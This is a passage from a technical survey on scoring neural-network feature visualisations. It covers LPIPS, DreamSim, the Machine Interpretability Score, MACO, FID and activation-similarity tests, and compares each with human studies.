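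Measuring an image's distance to the nearest photograph in a large collection avoids penalising it for showing the wrong scene. But the score then depends on the size of the collection, and an exact copy of any photograph in it gets the best possible score. Averaging the distance over many photographs favours images that resemble the typical photograph over unusual but equally natural ones. None of these methods measures perceptual realism, although a very large distance from every photograph may be a useful warning that an image looks unnatural.

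### Rerunning the prediction test with LPIPS

These metrics are better suited to the human prediction test with two photographs, because the test supplies its own references. A program can attempt the task by measuring which photograph looks more like the references.

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried simpler substitutes for human viewers, using only a unit's activations to predict how easy people would find it to interpret. Neither the local contrast of the unit's activation maps nor how sparsely it responded was meaningfully related to human accuracy.

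In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, David Klindt, Sophia Sanborn and colleagues used LPIPS to choose between the two photographs. Their program compares each photograph with the nine references that strongly excite the unit, and chooses the one with the closest match to any single reference. They compared its choices with people's for four blocks of layers in a ResNet50, and measured agreement by the area under a curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

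The AUC reached 0.71 in the two earlier blocks, which end at layers 10 and 23. Agreement was weaker in the two later blocks, so Klindt and colleagues restricted the rest of their work on this architecture to the first block. They called the metric a good first proxy with room for improvement. The weaker agreement in later blocks makes sense because LPIPS compares images patch by patch. Early units often respond to colours and textures, which small patches capture. A later unit might respond to dogs of any breed in any pose, and two photographs of dogs can look very different when compared this way.

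To score directions that no person had judged, Klindt and colleagues took the five images that excite each direction most and averaged the LPIPS similarity between every pair. By this score, the directions that a clustering algorithm found were more interpretable than single neurons. The researchers applied the same approach to recordings from monkey and human brains. However, LPIPS had been validated against human judgements of networks trained on ImageNet, while these directions came from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and from brains.

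### A machine score for 70 million units

DreamSim made the substitution work much better. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned the test into a number called the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). Let E⁺ be the nine references that strongly excite the unit and E⁻ the nine that hardly excite it. For a new photograph q, the program computes s(q, E), the average DreamSim similarity between q and the images in a set E. It then calculates how much more q resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

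Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the photograph that really does excite the unit and q⁻ the one that does not, the predicted probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly p responds to the number in square brackets. Suppose a zebra has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while a clear sky has 0.2 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.3, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6 for the number in square brackets. With α at 5, p is about 0.95. The MIS is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

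Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fitted only one number, α, to the human data, using 5% of the units that people had judged, which leaves little room for overfitting. Across all 767 units in the public dataset, the correlation between the MIS and human accuracy was 0.80. It dropped to about 0.5 when they replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, and to 0.70 with DISTS, another learned metric.

A correlation of 0.80 is close to the highest measurable with these data. Each human score comes from about 30 people, so if the true accuracy for a unit is 80%, the measured value is typically off by about 7 percentage points. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel simulated this sampling noise and estimated a ceiling of 0.82. They note that showing further improvement may require more human answers.

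Averages over whole networks make the metrics look more alike than they are. Human and machine averages correlated at 0.98 for both DreamSim and LPIPS, because errors on individual units largely cancel out. A metric can therefore rank networks correctly and still be inaccurate for a particular unit.

### The test on new units

Predicting new data is stronger evidence than fitting existing data, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed the MIS for previously untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. They selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from each network. The highest scores averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. They then recruited 236 people to take the usual test.

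People did best on the units with high scores, worst on those with low scores, and in between on randomly chosen units. Human and machine scores correlated at 0.85. Choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, so this figure does not show that the MIS works better on new units than on old ones. But the MIS correctly predicted the order of the three groups. This result is the strongest evidence in this literature that a perceptual metric can replace viewers for a specific task.

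After validating the score, the researchers computed it for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimated that doing the same with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

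These results share any flaws in the original test, including the elimination shortcut that Colin and colleagues measured. Δ(q) includes similarity to the weak references, so the program can use the shortcut too, and part of the ranking of 835 networks may reflect how easy elimination is.

The scores for an untrained ResNet-50 are another reason for caution. Its units scored well above 0.5, apparently because many of them responded to colour. A high score can therefore reflect nothing more than a colour shared by the photographs that excite a unit. After one pass through the training data, the average rose to about 0.93, then declined while the network's accuracy improved. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that training first produces simple detectors and later replaces them with more complex ones.

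Nearly all of this work used photographs as references. An appendix reports that the same program, applied to synthetic images without retuning, produces results that have a correlation of 0.95 with human accuracy. But that comparison uses averages over whole networks, and even LPIPS does well on such averages with photographs. It does not establish that DreamSim can distinguish a helpful visualisation of one unit from an unhelpful one, which a researcher choosing between two visualisation methods needs to know.

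### Computed clarity

Some researchers score the images that activate a unit without testing human viewers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool that converts each unit's example images into points in a space of meanings. Its clarity measure describes how easy it is to see a common theme in the examples, and its polysemanticity measure describes whether they fall into several distinct themes. The other two measures compare units, showing how similar their themes are and how much redundancy there is in a whole set.

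SemanticLens includes user studies that compare its measures of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity with human perception. This check is suitable for estimating what people see in a set of examples. It is less demanding than the test of the MIS on new units, because people can see a theme in the examples without being able to predict the unit's response. If the examples all show birds on branches, we can't tell from a high clarity score whether the unit detects the birds or the branches.

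### What four pathologists saw

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compare several metrics with experts' judgements of actual feature visualisations. They used a large transformer pretrained on pathology images to build a classifier, which they trained to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images from colorectal cancer patients. They then generated an image for each class by maximising its logit for 8,192 steps, using a Fourier basis much as the 2017 Distill method did.

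Four pathologists independently labelled real scans and generated images with one of the nine classes, or marked that they were uncertain. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means raters agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. κ was 0.75 for real scans and 0.31 for the class visualisations. If the pathologists had used all nine labels equally often, these values would mean that two of them agreed on about 78% of scans and 39% of visualisations.

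The study also included activation atlases, which arrange a network's internal activations on a map and reconstruct an image for each region. Agreement on the atlases fell sharply as the categories became finer, from 0.82 for broad groups of cancer to 0.58 for tissue types and 0.11 for closely related cancers. Pathologists also found closely related cancers hard to separate on real scans, so low agreement on a synthetic image does not necessarily mean that the image is bad.

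Gustav and colleagues then asked whether a computed score could stand in for the pathologists. They used LPIPS and DreamSim to measure the distance from each generated image to real images of each class. They also used Mahalanobis distance, which compares one image with the whole distribution of a class:

M(f) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the list of features for the generated image, μ is the average list for real images of the class, and Σ describes how the features vary together. Suppose two features are independent, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An image that differs from the average by 1 on only the first feature is at a distance of 0.5, while an image that differs by 1 on only the second is at a distance of 10. Mahalanobis distance doesn't require a single reference photograph, but it assumes that the features of a class follow a bell-shaped distribution.

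The perceptual and distributional metrics showed only "limited alignment" with the pathologists. An attribution score came closer on the simpler tasks, where it differed from the pathologists about as much as they differed from one another. That score multiplies activations by the gradient of each class logit, so it measures how much the activations contribute to a class in the classifier, not whether an image looks real.

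The metrics may have failed because they were unsuited to microscope images, or because an optimiser had made the images. DreamSim had learned from pictures of everyday objects, and the researchers did not retrain it on tissue. They tried LPIPS with AlexNet and with three pathology networks, but set all the channel weights in those networks to 1, so those weights did not reflect human judgements. Retraining DreamSim on pathologists' judgements of real scans and testing it on the generated images would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

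The pathologists' agreement also does not directly measure faithfulness. Gustav and colleagues state that they assessed whether experts interpreted the images consistently, not whether an image causally explains the classifier. Four experts could all call an image "tumour" for a reason unrelated to how the classifier recognises tumours.

### Small changes that overturn a metric

LPIPS and DreamSim are also networks, so they can have adversarial examples too. In a 2023 study, Abhijay Ghildyal and Feng Liu took two distorted copies of an image and altered the one that a perceptual similarity metric rated closer to the original, until the metric rated the other copy closer. Every metric they studied, including LPIPS, was vulnerable to changes that people could hardly see. Some changes designed to attack LPIPS also worked on other metrics, so agreement between two metrics doesn't prove that either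 is right.

Sara Ghazanfari and colleagues found a similar weakness in DreamSim in the same year. They proposed an alternative, LipSim, whose judgements come with a mathematical guarantee. It relies on a network f that cannot magnify differences. For any two images x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖

A network with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. In a simplified version of the argument, the distance between two images is the distance between the network's outputs for them. Changing an image by a length of ε moves its output by at most ε, so its distance from any reference also changes by at most ε. If copy A is at a distance of 0.5 from the original and copy B is at 0.9, no change to A shorter than 0.4 can make it appear farther away than B.

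The guarantee covers only very small changes. For an image 224 pixels square with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.4 spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers alters each by about 0.001, or a quarter of one brightness level. The guarantee is useful against an attacker who must keep a photograph looking the same. Feature visualisation starts from noise and changes the image by far more, so the guarantee is of little use for predicting where the search will end up. LipSim also agrees with people somewhat less on unaltered images than it would without its restriction, which limits what the network can learn.

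### Why an optimiser changes the meaning of a score

Using a metric to choose among finished images is fairly safe if its errors are unrelated to what people see. Suppose realism, as people would judge it, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric adds a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a researcher picks the image with the highest score out of 1,000, that score will be about 3.6 above average. About 2.9 of that comes from realism and 0.7 from error, so the chosen image is very likely to be good.

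An optimiser that follows the metric's gradient is free to alter images rather than choose from a fixed set. It can change an image in whichever direction raises the score fastest, even when the change is invisible to people or makes the image look worse. The metric's errors are then no longer random, because the optimisation selects for changes that the metric scores too highly. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed for classifiers, many tiny changes can add up to a large effect when they all follow the gradient.

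Ordinary validation is unlikely to reveal such errors. The final test of DreamSim used about 2,100 held-out triplets. If a metric failed badly on one image in a million, a test of that size would almost certainly miss the failure, but an optimiser might reach such an image in a few steps. The failure rate on ordinary images therefore doesn't limit the error that a search can produce.

Nanda and colleagues ran this risk when they used LPIPS both to guide their adversarial search and to score its results. A researcher would run the same risk by using DreamSim as the regulariser R in a visualisation method and then reporting a better DreamSim score as evidence of realism.

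Trying hundreds of settings and keeping those with the best score is a slower kind of optimisation that can do some of the same damage, as in Crook's objection to tuning by eye. The optimisation pressure would be much stronger if researchers trained networks to score well. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggested in 2023 that a model of human interpretability could help to optimise networks directly, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope for a version of the MIS that gradient descent can use. They also warn that this could produce models that "ace our metric" but remain obscure to people, and that someone might then trust such a model too much.

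### What a sound validation would need

Human answers would have to cover the images the metric will judge, which for feature visualisation means synthetic images from several methods, including methods not used to fit the metric. Photographs with added blur are a reasonable start, but refitting AlexNet showed that closer agreement with people on one set of distortions can worsen agreement elsewhere.

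Researchers should also compare the metric with human answers at the level where they will use the score. If they want to choose between two visualisations of one unit, a correlation between network averages is nearly irrelevant. They need to know how often the metric picks the visualisation that helps people more, and to estimate how much the human answers vary. With 30 people per unit, two visualisations whose true accuracies differ by 5 percentage points would often be ranked in the wrong order.

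What people should be asked depends on which quality the metric is meant to measure. For perceptual realism, they could judge which of two images looks more like a photograph. For human interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, defines a suitable quantity called explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

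The predictions must be about cases the explanation did not include. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, people were right 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% without any, so the utility was 7 percentage points. A metric that reproduced the 67% but not the 7 points would mostly be measuring how easy the task was. Checking the difference would also expose the elimination shortcut, provided people in the comparison group still saw the weak references.

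Before using a metric to guide a search, researchers would also have to optimise images against it, with the same number of steps and access to gradients as in real use, and show the results to people who had no part in fitting it. If the score keeps rising after people stop seeing any improvement, the metric is no longer useful past that point. They would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the generator or the network, because each change lets the optimiser reach different images.

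## MACO: fixing an image's frequencies and scoring the result automatically

The 2017 Distill recipe works poorly on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer. Fine waves were much stronger in these images than in photographs, even though the recipe's Fourier preconditioning slows their growth. Older networks such as VGG did not show the problem, and adding more random transformations did not solve it for modern ones. Fel and colleagues instead propose MACO, which doesn't let fine waves grow at all. They tested it with both automatic scores and human participants, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared.

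### Adjusting only the phase

Each of the waves that make up an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Shifting the phase by half a cycle swaps the light and dark bands without changing the wave's strength. A wave with magnitude r and phase φ is usually written r·e^(iφ).

MACO fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and searches only for the phases:

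φ* = argmax [average over τ of s(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))], with r = average over photographs of |F(x)|

F splits an image into waves, F⁻¹ puts the waves back together, and τ is a random transformation. The formula has no regulariser R or weight λ, and the program adjusts half as many numbers. Fel and colleagues needed only two transformations, compared with ten for the 2017 method. One adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, and the other enlarges a random crop that covers about 25% of the image on average. The search takes 256 steps.

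Phases alone can determine what an image shows. Suppose a row of pixels contains three waves with magnitudes 1, 1/2 and 1/4. If their crests meet at one point, the brightness there is 1.75 above average, and a viewer sees a bright spot. Changing the phases can scatter the crests and remove the spot. The typical deviation from average brightness along the row is about 0.8 in both cases, because it depends only on the magnitudes.

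Fel and colleagues justify this choice with research on human vision, which they say shows that people recognise objects by phase and not magnitude. If a program combines the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another, the result usually looks like the first. But one of the five papers they cite, by Guyader and colleagues, calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process" in its title, and amplitude is another word for magnitude.

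### What the constraint permits

MACO's constraint guarantees that an image will not contain too much fine detail, but Fel and colleagues go too far when they say it ensures that their visualisations lie in the space of natural images. Random phases combined with natural magnitudes produce cloudy noise that satisfies the constraint perfectly, while almost every real photograph violates it because its magnitudes differ from the average. Like total variation, the constraint contains no information about objects, so any shark that appears in the image must come from the network.

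The constraint also limits what MACO can show for units that respond to texture. In a photograph of a basket, the waves that match the spacing of the weave are unusually strong. MACO keeps these waves at their average strength, so it can gather them into a small patch of weave but cannot fill the picture with it. The 2017 method only discourages strong fine waves, so it can still produce them for a unit that responds to them consistently.

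*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a related problem in a method that changes a photograph to excite a unit. The method can use MACO's approach with the photograph's own magnitudes, but the resulting images were slightly noisier and lower in contrast. The researchers concluded that MACO was over-constrained for this purpose.

MACO can also add a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that mattered least to the search. MACO already computes the gradient for every pixel to find the gradient for the phases. To make the mask, it averages these pixel gradients over all the steps and makes the areas with small averages transparent.

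### Three automatic scores

For each method and network, Fel and colleagues scored 500 visualisations, each made by maximising the logit of one ImageNet class. All three scores require a target class for each image, so they do not work for hidden units.

The plausibility score is the distance between a visualisation and the nearest photograph of its class, measured using activations in the network's intermediate layers. Each image gets its own score, and lower is better. The transferability score is the percentage of visualisations that another classifier assigns to the intended class. Fel and colleagues computed it for six classifiers: MobileNet, VGG16, Xception, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and DenseNet.

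The remaining score is FID, which compares whole sets of images. A program runs the visualisations and a set of photographs through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, the formula reduces to

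(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ is the standard deviation. If the means are 0 and 2 and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the distance is 4 + 4 = 8. Multiplying every feature by 10 changes the means to 0 and 20 and the standard deviations to 10 and 30, so the distance becomes 400 + 400 = 800. The images are the same, and only the units of measurement have changed. Distances from different feature spaces are therefore not comparable. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, deal with this by dividing each distance by the distance that real validation photographs get in the same feature space.

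FID can also be zero for two sets that share no values. Suppose one set is half −1s and half 1s, and another is three quarters 0s, one eighth −2s and one eighth 2s. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the FID between them is 0. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Fault in Our Metrics* with two pentagons of points in a plane.

Small samples raise FID, and 500 images is a very small sample. Yang and colleagues note that a reliable covariance for 2,048 features requires far more than 2,048 images. When Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of ImageNet's training photographs against the full training set, the FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. These values are almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of photographs. If the pattern continued down to 500, which is uncertain, 500 real photographs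 would score over 80. The error from small samples matters less for ranking methods, provided it is similar for each.

### The benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier method and with a search that adjusts pixels directly. They tested two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and a convolutional network, ResNetV2. The transferability figures below are averages over the six classifiers:

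| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | 2017 method | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixel search | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| | 2017 method | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| | Pixel search | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |
| Transferability (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
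| | 2017 method | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO did best on every score, but by very different margins. On ResNetV2 it more than doubled transferability, while FID improved by less than 2%. Which network produced MACO's best images also depends on the score. ResNetV2's images have the worst FID of the three networks but are the easiest for other classifiers to recognise. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that no single score is sufficient and argue that the three scores together give a more complete picture.

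Combining the scores helps only if they have different weaknesses. Plausibility depends on a network's internal activations, and Nanda and colleagues showed that an image can look like noise to people while a network represents it almost exactly as it does a photograph. Such an image could have an excellent plausibility score. Transferability partly guards against this, because six other networks may not represent the image in the same way. But it also penalises an image that accurately shows a quirk of the network under study, and finding such quirks is one reason to make visualisations.

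### Why the benchmark leaves out learned priors

Fel and colleagues excluded every method that uses a generator or another learned prior. They explain that the prior forces images to look natural, so these methods would inevitably get better FID and plausibility scores. They also cite the attribution problem that generators create.

This is a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair, but it implies that a method can improve these scores without explaining the network any better. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing methods whose priors contain about the same amount of information.

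MACO has a milder version of the problem, because its magnitudes come from ImageNet, which the scores also use as their standard. The 2017 method also uses statistics from photographs, but its search can override them.

### Stronger activation, worse scores

To find out what each component of MACO contributes, Fel and colleagues removed them one after another for FlexiViT:

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
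|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| No transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| No mask or crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| No mask, crops or noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| 2017 method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| 2017 method, no transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and noise raised the logit from 5.05 to 11.7, but worsened FID from about 208 to 325. The images that activated the class unit most were therefore the least natural by this measure, even though every frequency had a natural strength. The optimiser can evidently create adversarial patterns by adjusting phases alone. Cropping and noise disrupt these patterns, much as jitter does in the 2017 recipe.

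The results also suggest that the fixed magnitudes alone do not explain MACO's success. Without transformations, MACO's FID is slightly worse than the 2017 method's, although its plausibility is slightly better. Adding transformations improves MACO's FID by 116 points and the 2017 method's by 54. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO benefits more from transformations, but the two methods used different transformations. Running the 2017 method with MACO's crops and noise would show how much of MACO's advantage comes from the fixed magnitudes.

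Full MACO's scores on FlexiViT also differ from those in the main comparison, where its plausibility was 1473 and its FID was 230.68. The settings were presumably different, so the scores are comparable only within each table.

### The study with 174 people

Fel and colleagues then tested whether the images help people predict what a network responds to. They used the occlusion task from 2021, in which viewers see two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guess which one activates the unit more. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, leaving 174.

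Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group saw images from the 2017 method, one saw MACO images with the transparency mask, one saw MACO images without it, and a control group saw no visualisations. The units were 19 output classes, including broccoli, llama and cowboy boot, in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT. Each participant completed 57 trials.

In a pilot with 42 people, the original rule for placing the squares often put one on the background, and even participants who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square to another object or to a different part of the same object.

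Compared with the control group, the log-odds of a correct answer were 0.92 higher for MACO without the mask and 0.69 higher with it. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and a difference of d in log-odds multiplies them by e^d. If the control group were right 60% of the time, for example, these differences would raise accuracy to about 79% and 75%.

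Both MACO groups also did significantly better than the group that saw images from the 2017 method, by 0.66 without the mask and 0.43 with it. The mask made no significant difference. The 2017 group did not do significantly better than the control group, which saw no visualisations. Its estimated advantage was 0.26, which would mean about 66% accuracy in the same example, so the images may have helped a little.

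This is much better evidence for MACO than the pictures alone, but the units were classes with familiar names. A participant who recognised broccoli in the visualisation could choose the copy in which the broccoli was less covered, so the experiment does not show that MACO would help with a hidden unit that responds to something harder to name. It also had no group that saw real photographs, which had helped viewers at least as much as synthetic images in the earlier experiments.

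### Did the study validate the scores?

The human study supports MACO much more than it supports the automatic scores. Both the scores and people's performance favoured MACO over the 2017 method, but with only two methods to compare, a score that ranked them at random would have agreed with the human result half the time. The study did not include the pixel search, which would have been a third method to rank.

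Differences between networks offer a slightly better check. People found ViT significantly harder to predict than ResNet50. Transferability was also worse for ViT, as other classifiers found MACO's images for it harder to recognise than those for ResNetV2. FID, however, was better for ViT. The comparison is only suggestive, because the human result combines all four groups, including the one without visualisations, and the benchmark may have used a different version of the ResNet. But it gives no reason to treat FID as a substitute for the human test.

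The MACO study could have tested the scores more thoroughly by also testing people on images from the reduced versions of the method. For example, people might have done worse with images made without crops, as the scores would predict, or just as well.

Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain the network effectively, and they do not claim that their scores measure understanding. They add that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature. Such a visualisation might score worse. The problem also affects MACO itself, which cannot depart from that spectrum.

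### Does FID agree with people about realism?

FID might still measure perceptual realism well, even if it cannot measure understanding. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of this, with about 207,000 judgements from 1,036 people on images from 41 generators trained on four datasets. Each participant saw 200 images one at a time, half of them real, and labelled each as real or fake. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, which would be 50% if people could not tell a generator's images from photographs.

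Apart from CIFAR-10, the simplest of the four datasets, they found no strong correlation between the human error rate and FID or the other common metrics based on Inception-v3. These are the results for six of the eleven ImageNet generators:

| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Human error rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | 4.29 | 30.9% |
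| Mask-GIT | 5.63 | 18.3% |
| RQ-Transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% |
| DiT with strong guidance | 17.24 | 33.0% |

StyleGAN-XL had the best FID of the six, but people found its images the easiest to identify as fake. DiT with strong guidance had the worst FID and fooled people most often. Guidance makes a generator's images fit their class more closely but reduces their variety.

FID also measures variety, which people judging single images cannot see. Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it did not explain the overall disagreement between FID and human judgement. GigaGAN, for example, had less variety than most of the diffusion models but a better FID. Variety probably does explain part of DiT's poor FID, because its images within each class were much less varied than the photographs.

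They trace much of the problem to Inception-v3, which tends to respond to whichever object determines its classification and ignore the rest of the image. When they replaced its features with DINOv2's, the distance agreed much better with human judgements. DreamSim's features also did well, except on ImageNet. Changing the features may not fully solve the problem, though. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that the behaviour of such distances still depends on the reference dataset, even with DINOv2 features.

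Smaller studies give mixed results. *HYPE* (2019) reports a rank correlation of −0.029 between FID and human judgements, where −1 would be perfect agreement. *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism* (Zhou, Luccioni and colleagues, 2019) found a moderate correlation of 0.41 for generated pictures of flooded streets in 20 styles. The correlation dropped to 0.15 or less when the features came from early layers of Inception-v3.

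FID is even less reliable when an optimiser targets it. Yang and colleagues trained generators to reduce this kind of distance directly, using Inception-v3 and two other networks. One generator reached an FID of 0.77, better than the 1.68 of real validation photographs, but people still preferred the real photographs in a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes across all its comparisons. In a stress test, they pushed another generator much harder towards good Inception-based scores. Its FID of 2.09 would normally suggest excellent images, but its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

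Measuring each image's distance to its nearest photograph, as the plausibility score does, may be more promising. Vashist and colleagues tested a similar measure with DINOv2 features. StyleGAN-XL and DiT with ordinary guidance had nearly the same FID, at 2.09 and 1.92, but their average nearest-photograph distances were 76.17 and 58.00. Stein and colleagues' participants also had a much higher error rate for DiT (28.6%) than for StyleGAN-XL (15.3%). One pair of models is not enough to validate the measure, and Fel and colleagues' version uses different features.

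All of this evidence comes from generators trained to imitate photographs, whose FIDs are mostly below 20. The visualisations in the MACO benchmark have FIDs between 230 and 347 and clearly aren't photographs. FID may work better for such large differences. Among the face generators that Stein and colleagues tested, the one with by far the worst FID, 34.88, was also the easiest for people to spot. The increase from 208 to 325 in the test without crops and noise therefore probably reflects a visible loss of realism. The gap between 312.66 and 318.15 on ResNetV2 is too small to support any conclusion about how the images look to people.

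## When a realistic visualisation misrepresents the network

Even a score that perfectly matched human judgements of realism would not show whether an image reflects how a network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues have made the most thorough case against judging visualisations by appearance. They modified networks so that the visualisations showed images of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before. Because few people will encounter a network manipulated in this way, Geirhos and colleagues also devised a test for unmodified networks, which examines the activations a visualisation produces rather than its appearance.

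### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats share features such as fur and paws, so they tend to activate some of the same units in the layers before the "cat" output. If a visualisation of that output shows what activates it in photographs, it should activate those units too. An image that gets a high "cat" score through other units activates the output in a different way from the photographs.

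Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), using images made with the 2017 recipe. They visualised output classes because, unlike hidden units, these have a known meaning. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, as an upper baseline, and for two photographs of different classes, as a lower one. They then compared the activations for visualisations with those for photographs of the same class.

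Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of activations and d is the difference between an activation's rank in one image and its rank in the other. Suppose a layer has only five units:

| Unit responds to | Cat photograph A | Cat photograph B | Aeroplane photograph | "Cat" visualisation |
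|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 9 | 6 | 3 | 40 |
| Ears | 7 | 8 | 2 | 90 |
| Sky | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Grass | 2 | 0 | 6 | 70 |
| Bricks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The ranks, from the top row down, are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for photograph A and 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 for photograph B. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The same calculation comparing photograph A with the aeroplane gives 0.2, and with the visualisation 0.3. The visualisation therefore scores (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17, on a scale where the lower baseline is 0 and the upper baseline is 1. The visualisation excites the ear unit more than any photograph does, but its overall pattern is hardly more cat-like than the aeroplane's.

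Geirhos and colleagues' comparison covered ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and comparing every pair of validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample of the pairs.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that their activations were about as similar to those of photographs of their own class as the activations of photographs from unrelated classes are to each other. Similarity rose only in the last third. Using cosine similarity or Pearson correlation instead gave the same result. Some rise near the end is unsurprising, because the search directly maximises an output there.

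Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but they would expect a good one to share features such as object parts with photographs in the network's middle layers. They found a mismatch in those layers too, and conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is broad for a test of one network and one visualisation method, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The comparison also treats each position in a layer separately, so a visualisation with ears scattered across the frame could score badly partly because its ears are in unusual places. The 2017 images are recognisable but hardly photographic, so the result shows that a meaningful-looking image can activate unusual units but leaves open whether a photorealistic one would.

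A photorealistic image is more likely to mislead by passing the test. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs that always show cows on grass, with a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would activate much the same units as the photographs, so it would pass, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. They therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient.

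### Should extreme images behave differently?

A defender of feature visualisation could reply that the test is unfair because the search pushes a unit far beyond its normal range, so the rest of the network may well respond unusually too. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, for example, an optimised image activated the model's face-selective area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper attributes this to the optimiser finding an input that matches the area's tuning better than photographs can, not to the model treating the image as a face in any everyday sense.

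Geirhos and colleagues tested a milder version of this reply, that visualisations fail only because they differ from the training photographs. They recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers.

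This rules out the idea that any unfamiliar image would fail, but it doesn't settle the matter. The new baselines compare unfamiliar photographs with one another, whereas the original test compares a synthetic image with ordinary photographs. Comparing heavily distorted photographs of cats with ordinary ones would be closer to the original test. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is, which is more or less what the defender claims.

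Even if the defender is right about why the visualisation fails, the image would still be weak evidence about what excites the unit in photographs.

### Starting from a photograph

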